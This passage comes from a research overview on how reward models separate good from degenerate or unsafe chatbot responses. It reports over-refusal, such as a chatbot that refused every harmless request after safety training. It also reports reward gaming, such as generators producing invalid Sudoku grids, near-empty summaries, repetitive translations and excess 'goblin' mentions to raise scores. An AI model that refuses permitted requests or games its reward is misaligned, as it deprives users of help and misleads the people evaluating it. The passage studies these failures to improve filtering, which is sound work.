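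The rule features enter the total score through a linear formula:

total score = reward-model score + w₁ × feature₁ + w₂ × feature₂ + …

To find the weights w, Mu and colleagues ranked the responses to each prompt by the rules and minimised a hinge loss over pairs:

loss = max(0, 1 + total score of worse response − total score of better response)

Unlike the Bradley-Terry loss, the hinge loss falls to zero once the better response leads by at least one point. Suppose the reward model gives a refusal 1.0 and bomb-making instructions 2.5. Without the rules, the loss is 2.5. If the rules add 2 to the refusal and subtract 2 from the instructions, the totals become 3.0 and 0.5, and the loss is zero. The rules have so few weights that fitting them takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts of each type were enough. With the largest grader, another response outscored the ideal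 one in only 0.3% of comparisons on prompts that called for a plain refusal.

However, the total score has a weakness as a threshold filter, because the hinge loss, like the Bradley-Terry loss, depends only on differences between responses to the same prompt and so leaves the reward model's offsets in place. The rule features are closer to an absolute scale, because the grader assesses each response on its own. A developer who wants to block disallowed content could therefore set a threshold on the grader's probability that a response contains it, without using the reward-model score. Mu and colleagues did something similar in their automatic evaluation, using a tuned cut-off to convert each proposition's probability into a yes or no. On the hand-labelled responses, the largest grader was right about disallowed content 97% of the time.

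A threshold chosen for safety would also be poor at filtering out nonsense. In an alternative version with weights set by hand, an ideal response scored 1, a disallowed one −1, and illogical and other unacceptable ones −1/3. Ranking nonsense above dangerous instructions makes sense for safety, but a cut-off between the two would let the nonsense through.

### Results of training with rules

Mu and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train three chatbots, each with a different reward. Researchers judged whether each response contained disallowed content and whether it refused a harmless request, without knowing which chatbot had written it.

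| Reward used in training | Not unsafe | Not over-refusing | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Helpfulness and human safety data | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Helpfulness and rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

F1 here is the harmonic mean of the first two columns, so it is high only when both are. The rules had the highest F1, but their lead of 1.3 points over the helpfulness-only chatbot is barely larger than its standard error of about 1.1.

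The table overstates how safe the helpfulness-only chatbot was. Its rate of safe responses appears to cover both the 283 prompts that called for an answer and the only 70 that called for a plain refusal. On 790 unsafe prompts from the WildChat collection, automatic checks found that only 69% of this chatbot's responses avoided disallowed content, compared with 96% for the chatbot trained with rules and 99.8% for the one trained with human safety data.

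F1 also gives unsafe responses and needless refusals equal weight. Switching from rules to human data lowers the rate of unsafe responses by 2.7 points and raises the rate of needless refusals by 12.3 points. If the two rates are compared directly, human data is better for a developer who considers an unsafe response more than about 4.5 times as bad as a needless refusal. These results describe trained chatbots, so they don't provide a catch rate or a false-alarm rate for a filter.

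### How safety data can reward needless refusals

The 84.7% figure comes from a second attempt. Mu and colleagues had asked experienced annotators to rate four responses to each safety prompt from 1 to 7, and turned the ratings into comparisons for the reward model. The first chatbot they trained with this reward model had a perfect safety record, but it also refused every harmless request in the test.

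The cause was an imbalance in the data. Only a third of the harmless prompts had a refusal among the worse responses, so across the safety data, refusals served as good examples about three times as often as bad ones. The safety data made up only 1% of the reward model's training data, but on harmless prompts the model still gave needless refusals almost the same average score as helpful answers. Mu and colleagues then added a refusal to the worse responses for every harmless prompt and retrained. The second chatbot still refused about 15% of harmless requests, including the question about stealing a base.

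A needless refusal is safe, so a filter that only screens for danger should pass it. But a developer can't rely on a score like this one alone to catch both unsafe and useless replies.

Tanwar and Atanasova's reward models trained only on harmlessness data are an extreme case. They scored the refusal higher for about 95% of the RewardBench prompts that a chatbot should refuse, but scored the helpful reply higher for only 6% of harmless prompts with alarming words. They were also poor measures of ordinary quality, scoring GPT-4 Turbo's answer higher than the much weaker Alpaca 7B's in only 18% of RewardBench's easy pairs between the two. A threshold on such a score would probably reject good responses more often than degenerate ones.

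### The spread of RewardBench safety scores

Public reward models vary just as widely. Among the examples Lambert and colleagues discussed in 2024, average accuracy on RewardBench's 740 safety pairs ranged from 52.9% to 92.2%. The table compares three of these models with Tanwar and Atanasova's averages on the same groups of prompts. Each figure is a within-prompt accuracy.

| Reward model | Dangerous requests | Offensive requests | Other prompts to refuse | Harmless prompts with alarming words |
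|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-8B | 93.0% | 97.0% | 100% | 87.2% |
| Qwen1.5-14B-Chat | 93.0% | 83.0% | 80.5% | 41.6% |
| UltraRM-13B | 18.0% | 21.0% | 66.2% | 94.8% |
| Small models, harmlessness data | 95.8% | 99.0% | 98.7% | 5.8% |
| Small models, helpfulness data | 0.2% | 18.7% | 11.5% | 91.4% |
| Small models, both | 41.6% | 87.0% | 86.1% | 63.9% |

ArmoRM distinguishes dangerous requests from harmless ones that sound similar. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat, a chatbot whose own probabilities can serve as a score, tends to favour refusing both, while UltraRM tends to favour complying with both. Training on both kinds of data doesn't guarantee a balance, since small models trained this way still preferred the dangerous answer in most pairs involving dangerous requests.

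The average can hide these habits. Refusal is the better response in 490 of the 740 pairs, so a reward model that always preferred refusals would score 66%. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat's average of 76.3% is only ten points higher.

In 2025, Malik and colleagues reported that the 21 top-ranked models on the harder RewardBench 2 scored between 88.1% and 96.9% on safety, where guessing gives 25%. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scored 96.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, acting as a judge, scored lowest. A good modern reward model has therefore learned much more about safety than OpenAI's helpfulness-only one had. But Malik and colleagues describe each of the 450 safety prompts as having one response that declines and three that comply. A reward model that scores refusals too highly could do well on these prompts, so it also needs to be tested on harmless ones.

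Both benchmarks also compare responses to the same prompt, but a safety filter may receive only a dangerous answer, with no refusal to compare it with.

### A cost model with a labelled zero point

Dai and colleagues tested whether comparisons of harmfulness produce a usable threshold. Crowdworkers judged which response in each pair was less harmful and separately labelled each response as safe or unsafe. A response counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence, fraud and self-harm.

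Dai and colleagues first trained an ordinary preference model on the harm comparisons alone. It ordered 69.5% of the test pairs correctly but matched only 55.4% of the safe and unsafe labels. About half of the responses collected in that round were unsafe, so 55.4% is little better than guessing. The scores of safe and unsafe responses overlapped so much that they found no workable threshold between them. This is the clearest evidence that a score can rank responses by harm and still fail as a filter.

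The failure is partly due to the fact that only about 15% of the pairs had one safe and one unsafe response, so most comparisons held no information about where the line between safe and unsafe lies. Meta's safety data for Llama 2 also had few such pairs.

The solution was a cost model, which uses the same comparisons but adds the labels to the loss. A higher cost means more harm. Let s be +1 for an unsafe response and −1 for a safe one:

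loss = −log σ(cost of more harmful response − cost of less harmful response) − log σ(s × cost), with the last term added for each of the two responses

The added terms push the costs of unsafe responses above zero and those of safe responses below it. Suppose both responses in a pair are safe, and the model ranks them correctly but gives them costs of 3 and 1. The loss is 4.49 because both costs have the wrong sign. Subtracting 4 from each leaves the comparison term unchanged and reduces the loss to 0.49. An arbitrary offset for a prompt now raises the loss, as it does when Rho and Lee fix the score of rejecting every response at zero. Dai and colleagues similarly interpret their zero as the cost of an imaginary response on the border between safe and unsafe.

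With the labels, accuracy on safe and unsafe responses rose from 55.4% to 95.6%. Accuracy at ranking pairs also improved, from 69.5% to 74.5%.

Later rounds were harder. Dai and colleagues trained the chatbot against this cost model, added prompts their researchers wrote to provoke unsafe answers, and repeated the process twice. The cost model's accuracy on the safety labels was 84.5% in the second round and 85.9% in the third. By the third round, only about 11% of the collected responses were unsafe. If the test set had the same mix, calling every response safe would have been about 89% accurate.

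A cost model trained and tested on balanced data from all three rounds reached 85.8% accuracy. If its errors were equally common on safe and unsafe responses, and 1% of a product's responses were unsafe, only about 6% of the responses it rejected would be unsafe. This is no better than the estimate for Llama 2's safety threshold at the same base rate. A labelled zero point provides a threshold, but the filter is still too imprecise when failures are rare.

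Crowdworkers also agreed with each other more often when they judged helpfulness and safety separately. They agreed on 69.0% of helpfulness comparisons and 66.5% of safety comparisons, compared with 61.7% when they had to give one overall preference.

### Scores that follow a written policy

A fixed zero point sets the same line between safe and unsafe for everyone, but a film studio may accept descriptions of violence that a language-learning app would reject. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues, 2026) presents a reward model that takes the safety policy as input along with the conversation, so developers can change the rules without retraining it.

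The model is a language model that answers "safe" or "unsafe", and its score comes from the probabilities of those words. One part of the training rewards the correct label. Jiang and colleagues varied the policies for this part by inserting new rules, including some that turned a previously safe response into a violation. The other part uses the same response under a stricter and a looser version of a policy, and teaches the model how the score should change with strictness. Most preference training instead compares two responses under one unstated standard.

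They measured F1, the harmonic mean of precision and catch rate. On CoSApien, a set of 200 prompts with unusual policies that they had kept out of training, their model scored 0.946. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, scored 0.840, and Google's ShieldGemma-9B scored 0.869. Their model was also better calibrated, with an error of 0.076, compared with 0.169 for Llama Guard 3 and 0.156 for ShieldGemma-9B.

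The gains are smaller elsewhere. On DynaBench, a harder set of custom policies, Llama Guard 3 scored 0.131, but the general chatbot Jiang and colleagues started with already scored 0.734, and their training raised this to 0.758. On WildGuardMix, a more conventional safety dataset, the new model and the two dedicated classifiers scored within 0.003 of each other. A configurable model therefore helps most when a product's rules differ from common safety norms.

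The model also follows the written policy only in part. Jiang and colleagues tested it on responses that violated a single rule, and it flagged 84% of them under the full policy. It still flagged about 72% when they deleted that rule, and about 14% when they replaced it with a rule that explicitly allowed the content. A developer who wants the filter to permit something should say so in the policy, since omitting a ban isn't enough.

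### What a reward score adds to a safety classifier

A safety classifier already sorts responses into safe and unsafe, as a safety filter must, so a reward score is worth computing only if it adds something. Jiang and colleagues argue that it can during training. Ordinary classifiers often output probabilities close to zero or one, which work well for passing or rejecting a response but give a chatbot little reward for becoming slightly safer. Dai and colleagues found that training against a plain classifier's output improved harmlessness much less than training against their cost model. Filtering requires only a reliable decision, so this advantage doesn't carry over.

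Ball and Haupt (2026), in *Don't Walk the Line*, tested a system that uses both. Their method, Boundary Guidance, trains a chatbot whose replies must pass a safety classifier. The classifier gives each response a probability t of being unsafe, and the system blocks it if t is at least 0.5. Errors are most likely near that cut-off, so the training rewards distance from it:

reward = reward-model score + |t − 0.5|

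A response with t = 0.45 gets only 0.05 from the second term, while one with t = 0.02 or t = 0.98 gets 0.48. The term rewards even a clearly unsafe response because the classifier can easily block it. Ball and Haupt prove that the system is least useful when t is exactly at the best cut-off, assuming that a higher t never makes blocking less valuable or passing more valuable.

The study used the leading Skywork reward model for the score and Llama Guard 2 as the classifier, and trained four chatbots with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. GPT-4.1 rated the output of the whole system, with a blocked reply counting as completely harmless and completely unhelpful. Average harmfulness fell for all four chatbots. For Qwen2.5-7B, it fell from 0.19 to 0.04, while helpfulness stayed about the same.

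Ball and Haupt then removed the reward model and trained on |t − 0.5| alone. The three larger chatbots did about as well as before, and for two of them harmfulness fell even further. The smallest one started refusing almost everything, and its helpfulness rating dropped by 34%. The reward score therefore helped mainly by preventing that collapse. A strong classifier mattered too. When ShieldGemma-2B replaced Llama Guard 2 in training without a reward model, Qwen2.5-7B's helpfulness fell from 2.99 to 2.10.

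In a similar comparison, Mu and colleagues trained a medium-sized chatbot on safety prompts with the rule-based score alone. It produced about as little unsafe content as the chatbot trained with both scores, but it answered 91.3% of harmless requests instead of 93.7%. In both studies, most of the safety improvement came from the classifier or the rules, and the reward model helped keep the chatbot useful.

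The same division makes sense for a filter. A reward score is most useful for catching bad answers that a safety classifier isn't meant to flag, such as a harmless answer about eggs to a question about tax. It may do little to detect danger, and adding it to the safety score can let dangerous answers through. Suppose a dangerous answer gets 5 for helpfulness and −3 for safety, while a clumsy but harmless one gets 1 and 0. The totals are 2 and 1, so a cut-off of 1.5 passes the dangerous answer and rejects the harmless one. Separate cut-offs avoid this because a high helpfulness score can't make up for failing the safety cut-off.

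A developer can test whether the reward score also helps with safety by setting the safety classifier's threshold, collecting the responses that pass, and having people label the unsafe ones. If the unsafe responses have reward scores no lower than the rest, a cut-off on the reward score would only add false alarms to the safety check.

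## Whether the separation holds when responses change or the score is optimised

Developers usually choose a threshold by scoring responses from an existing chatbot. Later versions of the chatbot respond differently, sometimes because developers trained them to score higher on the same reward model. A threshold that once caught 90% of degenerate responses may catch far fewer from a later version, even though the reward model hasn't changed.

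### One overrated response in three uses

A developer can use a reward model to score each finished response once, to pick the highest-scoring of several responses, or to train the chatbot. Suppose one in 1,000 responses to a prompt is nonsense that the reward model scores half a point above all the others.

A filter passes the nonsense, which still makes up only about 0.1% of replies. A system that draws N responses and sends the highest-scoring one will send the nonsense whenever it is drawn, with probability 1 − 0.999^N. Training the chatbot to maximise the score can increase its share much more. If the penalty for drifting from the starting chatbot has strength β = 0.05 and all other responses score equally, a half-point lead multiplies the odds of the nonsense by e^(0.5/0.05), or about 22,000, at the optimum.

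| Use of the score | Share of replies that are nonsense |
|---|---|
| Filter each response once | 0.1% |
| Send the best of 16 | 1.6% |
| Send the best of 64 | 6% |
| Send the best of 512 | 40% |
| Train to the optimum | 96% |

Real training may stop well short of the optimum, but it pushes in that direction.

Picking the highest-scoring response relies on scores at the top of the scale. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, calculate that when a system picks the best of 64 responses, about half of its picks come from the top 1% of scores. Errors that affect only the top 0.1% barely matter until the system draws about 1,000 responses. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) likewise traces over-optimisation in training mainly to errors among high-scoring responses. A filter relies on scores at the bottom of the scale, so a reward model that filters well can still be a poor training target.

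Gui and colleagues also tested whether selecting responses by score did harm in 65 combinations of a task and a reward model, with 32 responses to each prompt. In six combinations, all of which involved writing code, the top-scoring eighth of responses contained a smaller share of correct answers than the whole set. With InternLM2-7B, picking the highest-scoring of 32 programs lowered the share that worked by 17 percentage points compared with picking one at random.

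A bad group of responses can also win because its scores vary more. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, found that wrong answers to mathematics and coding problems had lower average scores than correct ones but often a wider spread. For normally distributed scores, they estimate the number of samples at which the best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one:

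N = exp[(difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)]

If acceptable responses have a mean score of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, and degenerate ones have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, the formula gives a crossover at 90 samples. But the formula is only a first approximation and ignores how common each group is. If 1% of responses are degenerate, the median best score of the degenerate group doesn't overtake that of the acceptable group until about two million samples. A wide spread of scores is therefore more dangerous for common failures, such as wrong answers to hard problems, than for rare loops. Rare failures become dangerous when the reward model consistently scores them highly, as in the nonsense example.

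### Unfamiliar prompts and unfamiliar responses

Even without optimisation, a reward model may receive text unlike its training data, a problem called distribution shift. In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023), LeVine, Pikus and colleagues tested whether unfamiliar prompts or unfamiliar responses do more harm. They took pairs of English summaries, translated the prompts, the responses or both into French, Spanish and German, and measured an OpenAssistant reward model's within-prompt accuracy and calibration error.

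| Translated text | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Prompt | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| Responses | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Both | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the responses reduced accuracy more than three times as much as translating the prompt did, and only translating the responses made calibration worse. This matters for a filter because a new chatbot version changes the responses even if users keep asking the same questions.

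LeVine and colleagues also inserted, deleted and replaced random words in the responses. With a few changes, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the reward model became overconfident. With many changes, confidence fell too, and calibration was better than on the original text. Slightly odd responses may be more of a problem than obvious gibberish. However, the study used one small reward model and one task, and it altered both responses in a pair. It doesn't show how many altered responses would fall below a fixed threshold.

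### Measurements while the chatbot is training

Training the chatbot also shifts its responses, which look less and less like the starting chatbot's response pairs that the reward model learned from. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that even unlimited data from the starting chatbot generally can't fix this, because the reward model that best fits the old responses usually isn't the best fit for the new ones.

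They periodically retrained the reward model on the same pairs, giving more weight to pairs that the current chatbot was more likely to write:

weight = (current probability of A × current probability of B) / (starting probability of A × starting probability of B)

These ratios vary enormously, so they were shrunk heavily before use. On a summarisation task, a separate reward model scored the trained chatbot's summaries higher than reference summaries 73.6% of the time, compared with 62.9% under ordinary training.

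Besides reweighting, Ackermann and colleagues began measuring the chatbot's drift from its latest version instead of the original one each time they retrained the reward model. In a single-run comparison, this change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. About a third of the gain therefore appeared only after they added the rest of the method, mainly the updated reward model.

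*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) provides more direct evidence on separation. Agnihotri and Kapoor first calibrated a 26-billion-parameter judge on 1,024 responses from four other chatbots, then left it unchanged. They trained a small chatbot, Qwen3-1.7B, on mathematics for 100 steps, using the judge's estimate of the probability that each final answer was correct as the reward. The judge never saw the reference answers. A separate program compared all 25,600 training responses with them.

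Over the whole run, the judge separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUC of 0.956. Its average reward stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below the chatbot's true accuracy, with no sign that the chatbot was learning to exploit it. The separation was weaker when training used only problems that the starting chatbot mostly failed. The AUC was then 0.89, and the average reward was 0.28 although only 17% of answers were correct. A filter with a threshold of 0.5 would have rejected about 90% of the wrong answers but also 35% of the correct ones.

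These results show that a score can remain useful during training, at least for a short run. But the judge estimated correctness, not human preference, and the failures were wrong answers. In the main run, the share of test responses cut off at the length limit rose from 4.3% to 9.7%. It rose to 9.2% when the reward came from the answer key, so training can make truncation more common even without a flawed reward. A filter set up before training would then have to catch a different mix of failures.

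### How bad text earns a high reward

*Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2022) identifies wrong labels, biased data and missing data as three sources of overrated text. The paper defines reward gaming as a text generator converging on high rewards while producing low-quality output.

To test the effect of wrong labels, Pang and colleagues trained a reward model to recognise valid Sudoku grids. Of one million training examples, 500 were invalid grids labelled as valid, and these were the only examples that ended in 7. The reward model was 99.3% accurate on test data, but it accepted all of 1,000 other invalid grids ending in 7. When they used it to train a generator, about 85% of the outputs soon ended in 7. The average reward rose above 0.8, yet fewer than 15% of the grids were valid. A generator trained only to imitate the examples labelled valid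 produced valid grids 74.7% of the time.

Biased data had a similar effect on machine translation. Experts had marked 98.3% of ellipses ("...") as free of errors, so the reward model learned to score them highly. After training, more than three quarters of the translations contained an ellipsis. In other runs, the translation model overused "conduct" or "in accordance with" instead.

The missing-data examples most closely resemble degenerate chatbot responses. One reward model scored summaries for faithfulness to their source, but its training data contained no summaries shorter than seven tokens. After a summarisation model was trained on this reward, more than 90% of its summaries were at most two tokens long. A near-empty summary contains almost nothing that could be unfaithful, so a filter using that reward would have passed it.

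Pang and colleagues also trained a translator to raise its score on BLEURT, a learned measure of translation quality. Only 0.02% of BLEURT's training examples were highly repetitive. On long source texts, translations in which more than 40% of three-token sequences were repeats scored 42.7 on average, compared with 42.3 for those with less than 20%. BLEURT therefore didn't penalise repetition, and the translations became more repetitive as the translator was trained. BLEURT isn't a chatbot reward model, and this repetition is milder than a full loop.

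The problem has also appeared in newer systems. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The chatbot exploited the pattern until training collapsed.

### Lowering the score of unfamiliar responses

If a reward model is least reliable on unusual text, a system can trust high scores less when the text is unusual. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, apply this idea, called pessimism, to choosing the best of N responses. They train a second, smaller network to predict the reward model's internal representation of a response, using typical responses from the chatbot. The prediction tends to be accurate on familiar text and poor on unfamiliar text, so the error serves as a penalty:

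adjusted score = reward-model score − λ × squared prediction error

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose an unusual response scores 3 with a squared error of 4, and a typical one scores 2 with a squared error of 0.5. If λ is 0.5, the adjusted scores are 1 and 1.75, so the system picks the typical response.

Yu and colleagues tested this with up to 512 responses per question from a small Llama chatbot. They trained the second network only on the school problems in GSM8K. The table shows the accuracy of the chosen answers at the best sample size and at 512 samples.

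| Selection by | GSM8K, best / at 512 | MATH-500, best / at 512 | BIG-Bench Hard, best / at 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward score | 79.3% / 71.5% | 11.5% / 8.5% | 17.3% / 1.7% |
| Reward score and penalty | 82.6% / 81.1% | 12.3% / 10.1% | 18.5% / 11.0% |
| Penalty only | 81.3% / 80.3% | 13.6% / 11.9% | 22.9% / 22.1% |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K, but on the two harder sets, choosing the most familiar response worked better than any method that used the reward score. That result reflects how badly the reward model ranked those answers as much as it reflects the quality of the penalty.

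In one example, a wrong answer reached the 99.8th percentile of reward scores. In the problem, Sarah does 400 pounds of laundry, four times as much as David, and Raymond does half as much as Sarah. The task is to find the difference between Raymond's and David's amounts, which is 100 pounds. The response halved David's amount instead of Sarah's and got 50, but its long, orderly working earned a high score. With the penalty, the response fell to 996th out of 1,000.

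Yu and colleagues attribute the large prediction error to the response's failure to put its answer in the required format, so the penalty probably didn't detect the arithmetic mistake. An unusual but correct answer could also produce a large error and lose points. If the chatbot often loops, the typical responses used to train the second network will include loops, and the network may learn to treat them as familiar. As a filter, the penalty is therefore better suited to catching strange, rare outputs than a chatbot's habitual failures.

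### The goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how a reward spread an odd habit through ChatGPT. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI later traced the habit to the training of an optional "Nerdy" personality. Responses with that personality made up 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of the "goblin" mentions, about 78 times as many per response as the rest.

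OpenAI compared responses to the same task with and without the creature words. The reward for the Nerdy personality tended to be higher for the responses with them in 76.2% of the datasets examined. During training, use of the words rose by nearly the same proportion in responses without the Nerdy prompt as in responses with it, even though OpenAI applied the reward only with that prompt.

A filter built on the same reward wouldn't have caught the habit, because mentioning a goblin usually raised a response's score. Raising the threshold would probably have increased the share of passing responses that mentioned goblins. Most of these responses also weren't degenerate. OpenAI notes that a single "little goblin" could be harmless or even charming, and that the problem was how often the word appeared across many conversations. A simple word count across conversations can measure that frequency,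 but a filter can't if it judges one response at a time.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, removed the reward that had encouraged creature words, and filtered those words out of training data. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training, and many examples in its fine-tuning data contained the words. It used them more than GPT-5.4 did, although it never launched with the Nerdy personality. A habit can therefore continue after the reward that caused it is removed.

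### Keeping the filter separate from the training reward

In practice, the filter should use a different reward model from the one used in training. Suppose true quality and the training reward's error are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A response with a score of 4 then has an expected quality of 2 and an expected error of 2. Rescoring it with the same reward model gives 4 again. A second model whose errors are unrelated to the first's would give it 2 on average, equal to its expected quality.

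The benefit shrinks if the two models make similar mistakes. If their errors have the same spread and a correlation of 0.5, the second model would score the response 3 on average. Two reward models with different names and sizes may have been trained on the same preference pairs, such as those in HH-RLHF, and wrong or missing labels in that data can cause errors in both.

OpenAI warns that a rewarded habit can also spread when developers reuse a model's outputs as fine-tuning or preference data. If annotators or an older reward model preferred responses full of goblins in that data, a new filter trained on it could learn the same preference. Retraining changes some errors, as the switch from ellipses to "conduct" suggests, but it doesn't remove the patterns in the labels.

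A filter can also become part of training by accident. If developers fine-tune the next chatbot only on responses that passed the filter, they select for whatever the filter overrates. They then need another check that was not used to choose the data.

The safest arrangement combines a reward model trained on separately collected preferences with checks that aren't trained on preferences, such as counting repetitions and recording whether each response hit the length limit. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) also recommends tracking score distributions, rejection rates and disagreements between verifiers. If the training reward keeps rising while an independent score stays flat, developers should have people read the responses.

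### Measuring how fast separation decays

A fixed reward model always gives the same text the same score, so rescoring an old test set cannot show whether the separation has weakened as the chatbot changed. The available results differ on how quickly it weakens. Pang and colleagues' Sudoku generator exploited its reward soon after training began, while Agnihotri and Kapoor's judge held up for 100 steps.

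To test whether the separation holds for degenerate responses, researchers would set a score threshold before training and save the chatbot at regular intervals. From each saved version, they would draw random responses and the highest-scoring of 16, 64 and 512, have people label them, and measure the threshold's catch rate and false-alarm rate for each kind of failure. They would plot these rates against the chatbot's drift from its starting point, because the same number of training steps can change a chatbot by very different amounts in different runs.

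The experiment should compare the training reward with two other reward models, one trained on the same preference pairs and one on pairs from different annotators and chatbots. If only the training reward's catch rate falls, a second model trained on the same pairs is enough for filtering. If that model's catch rate also falls, the filter has to be trained on different data. If all three catch rates fall, different data alone won't be enough, and developers will have to label fresh responses and reset the threshold as the chatbot changes.
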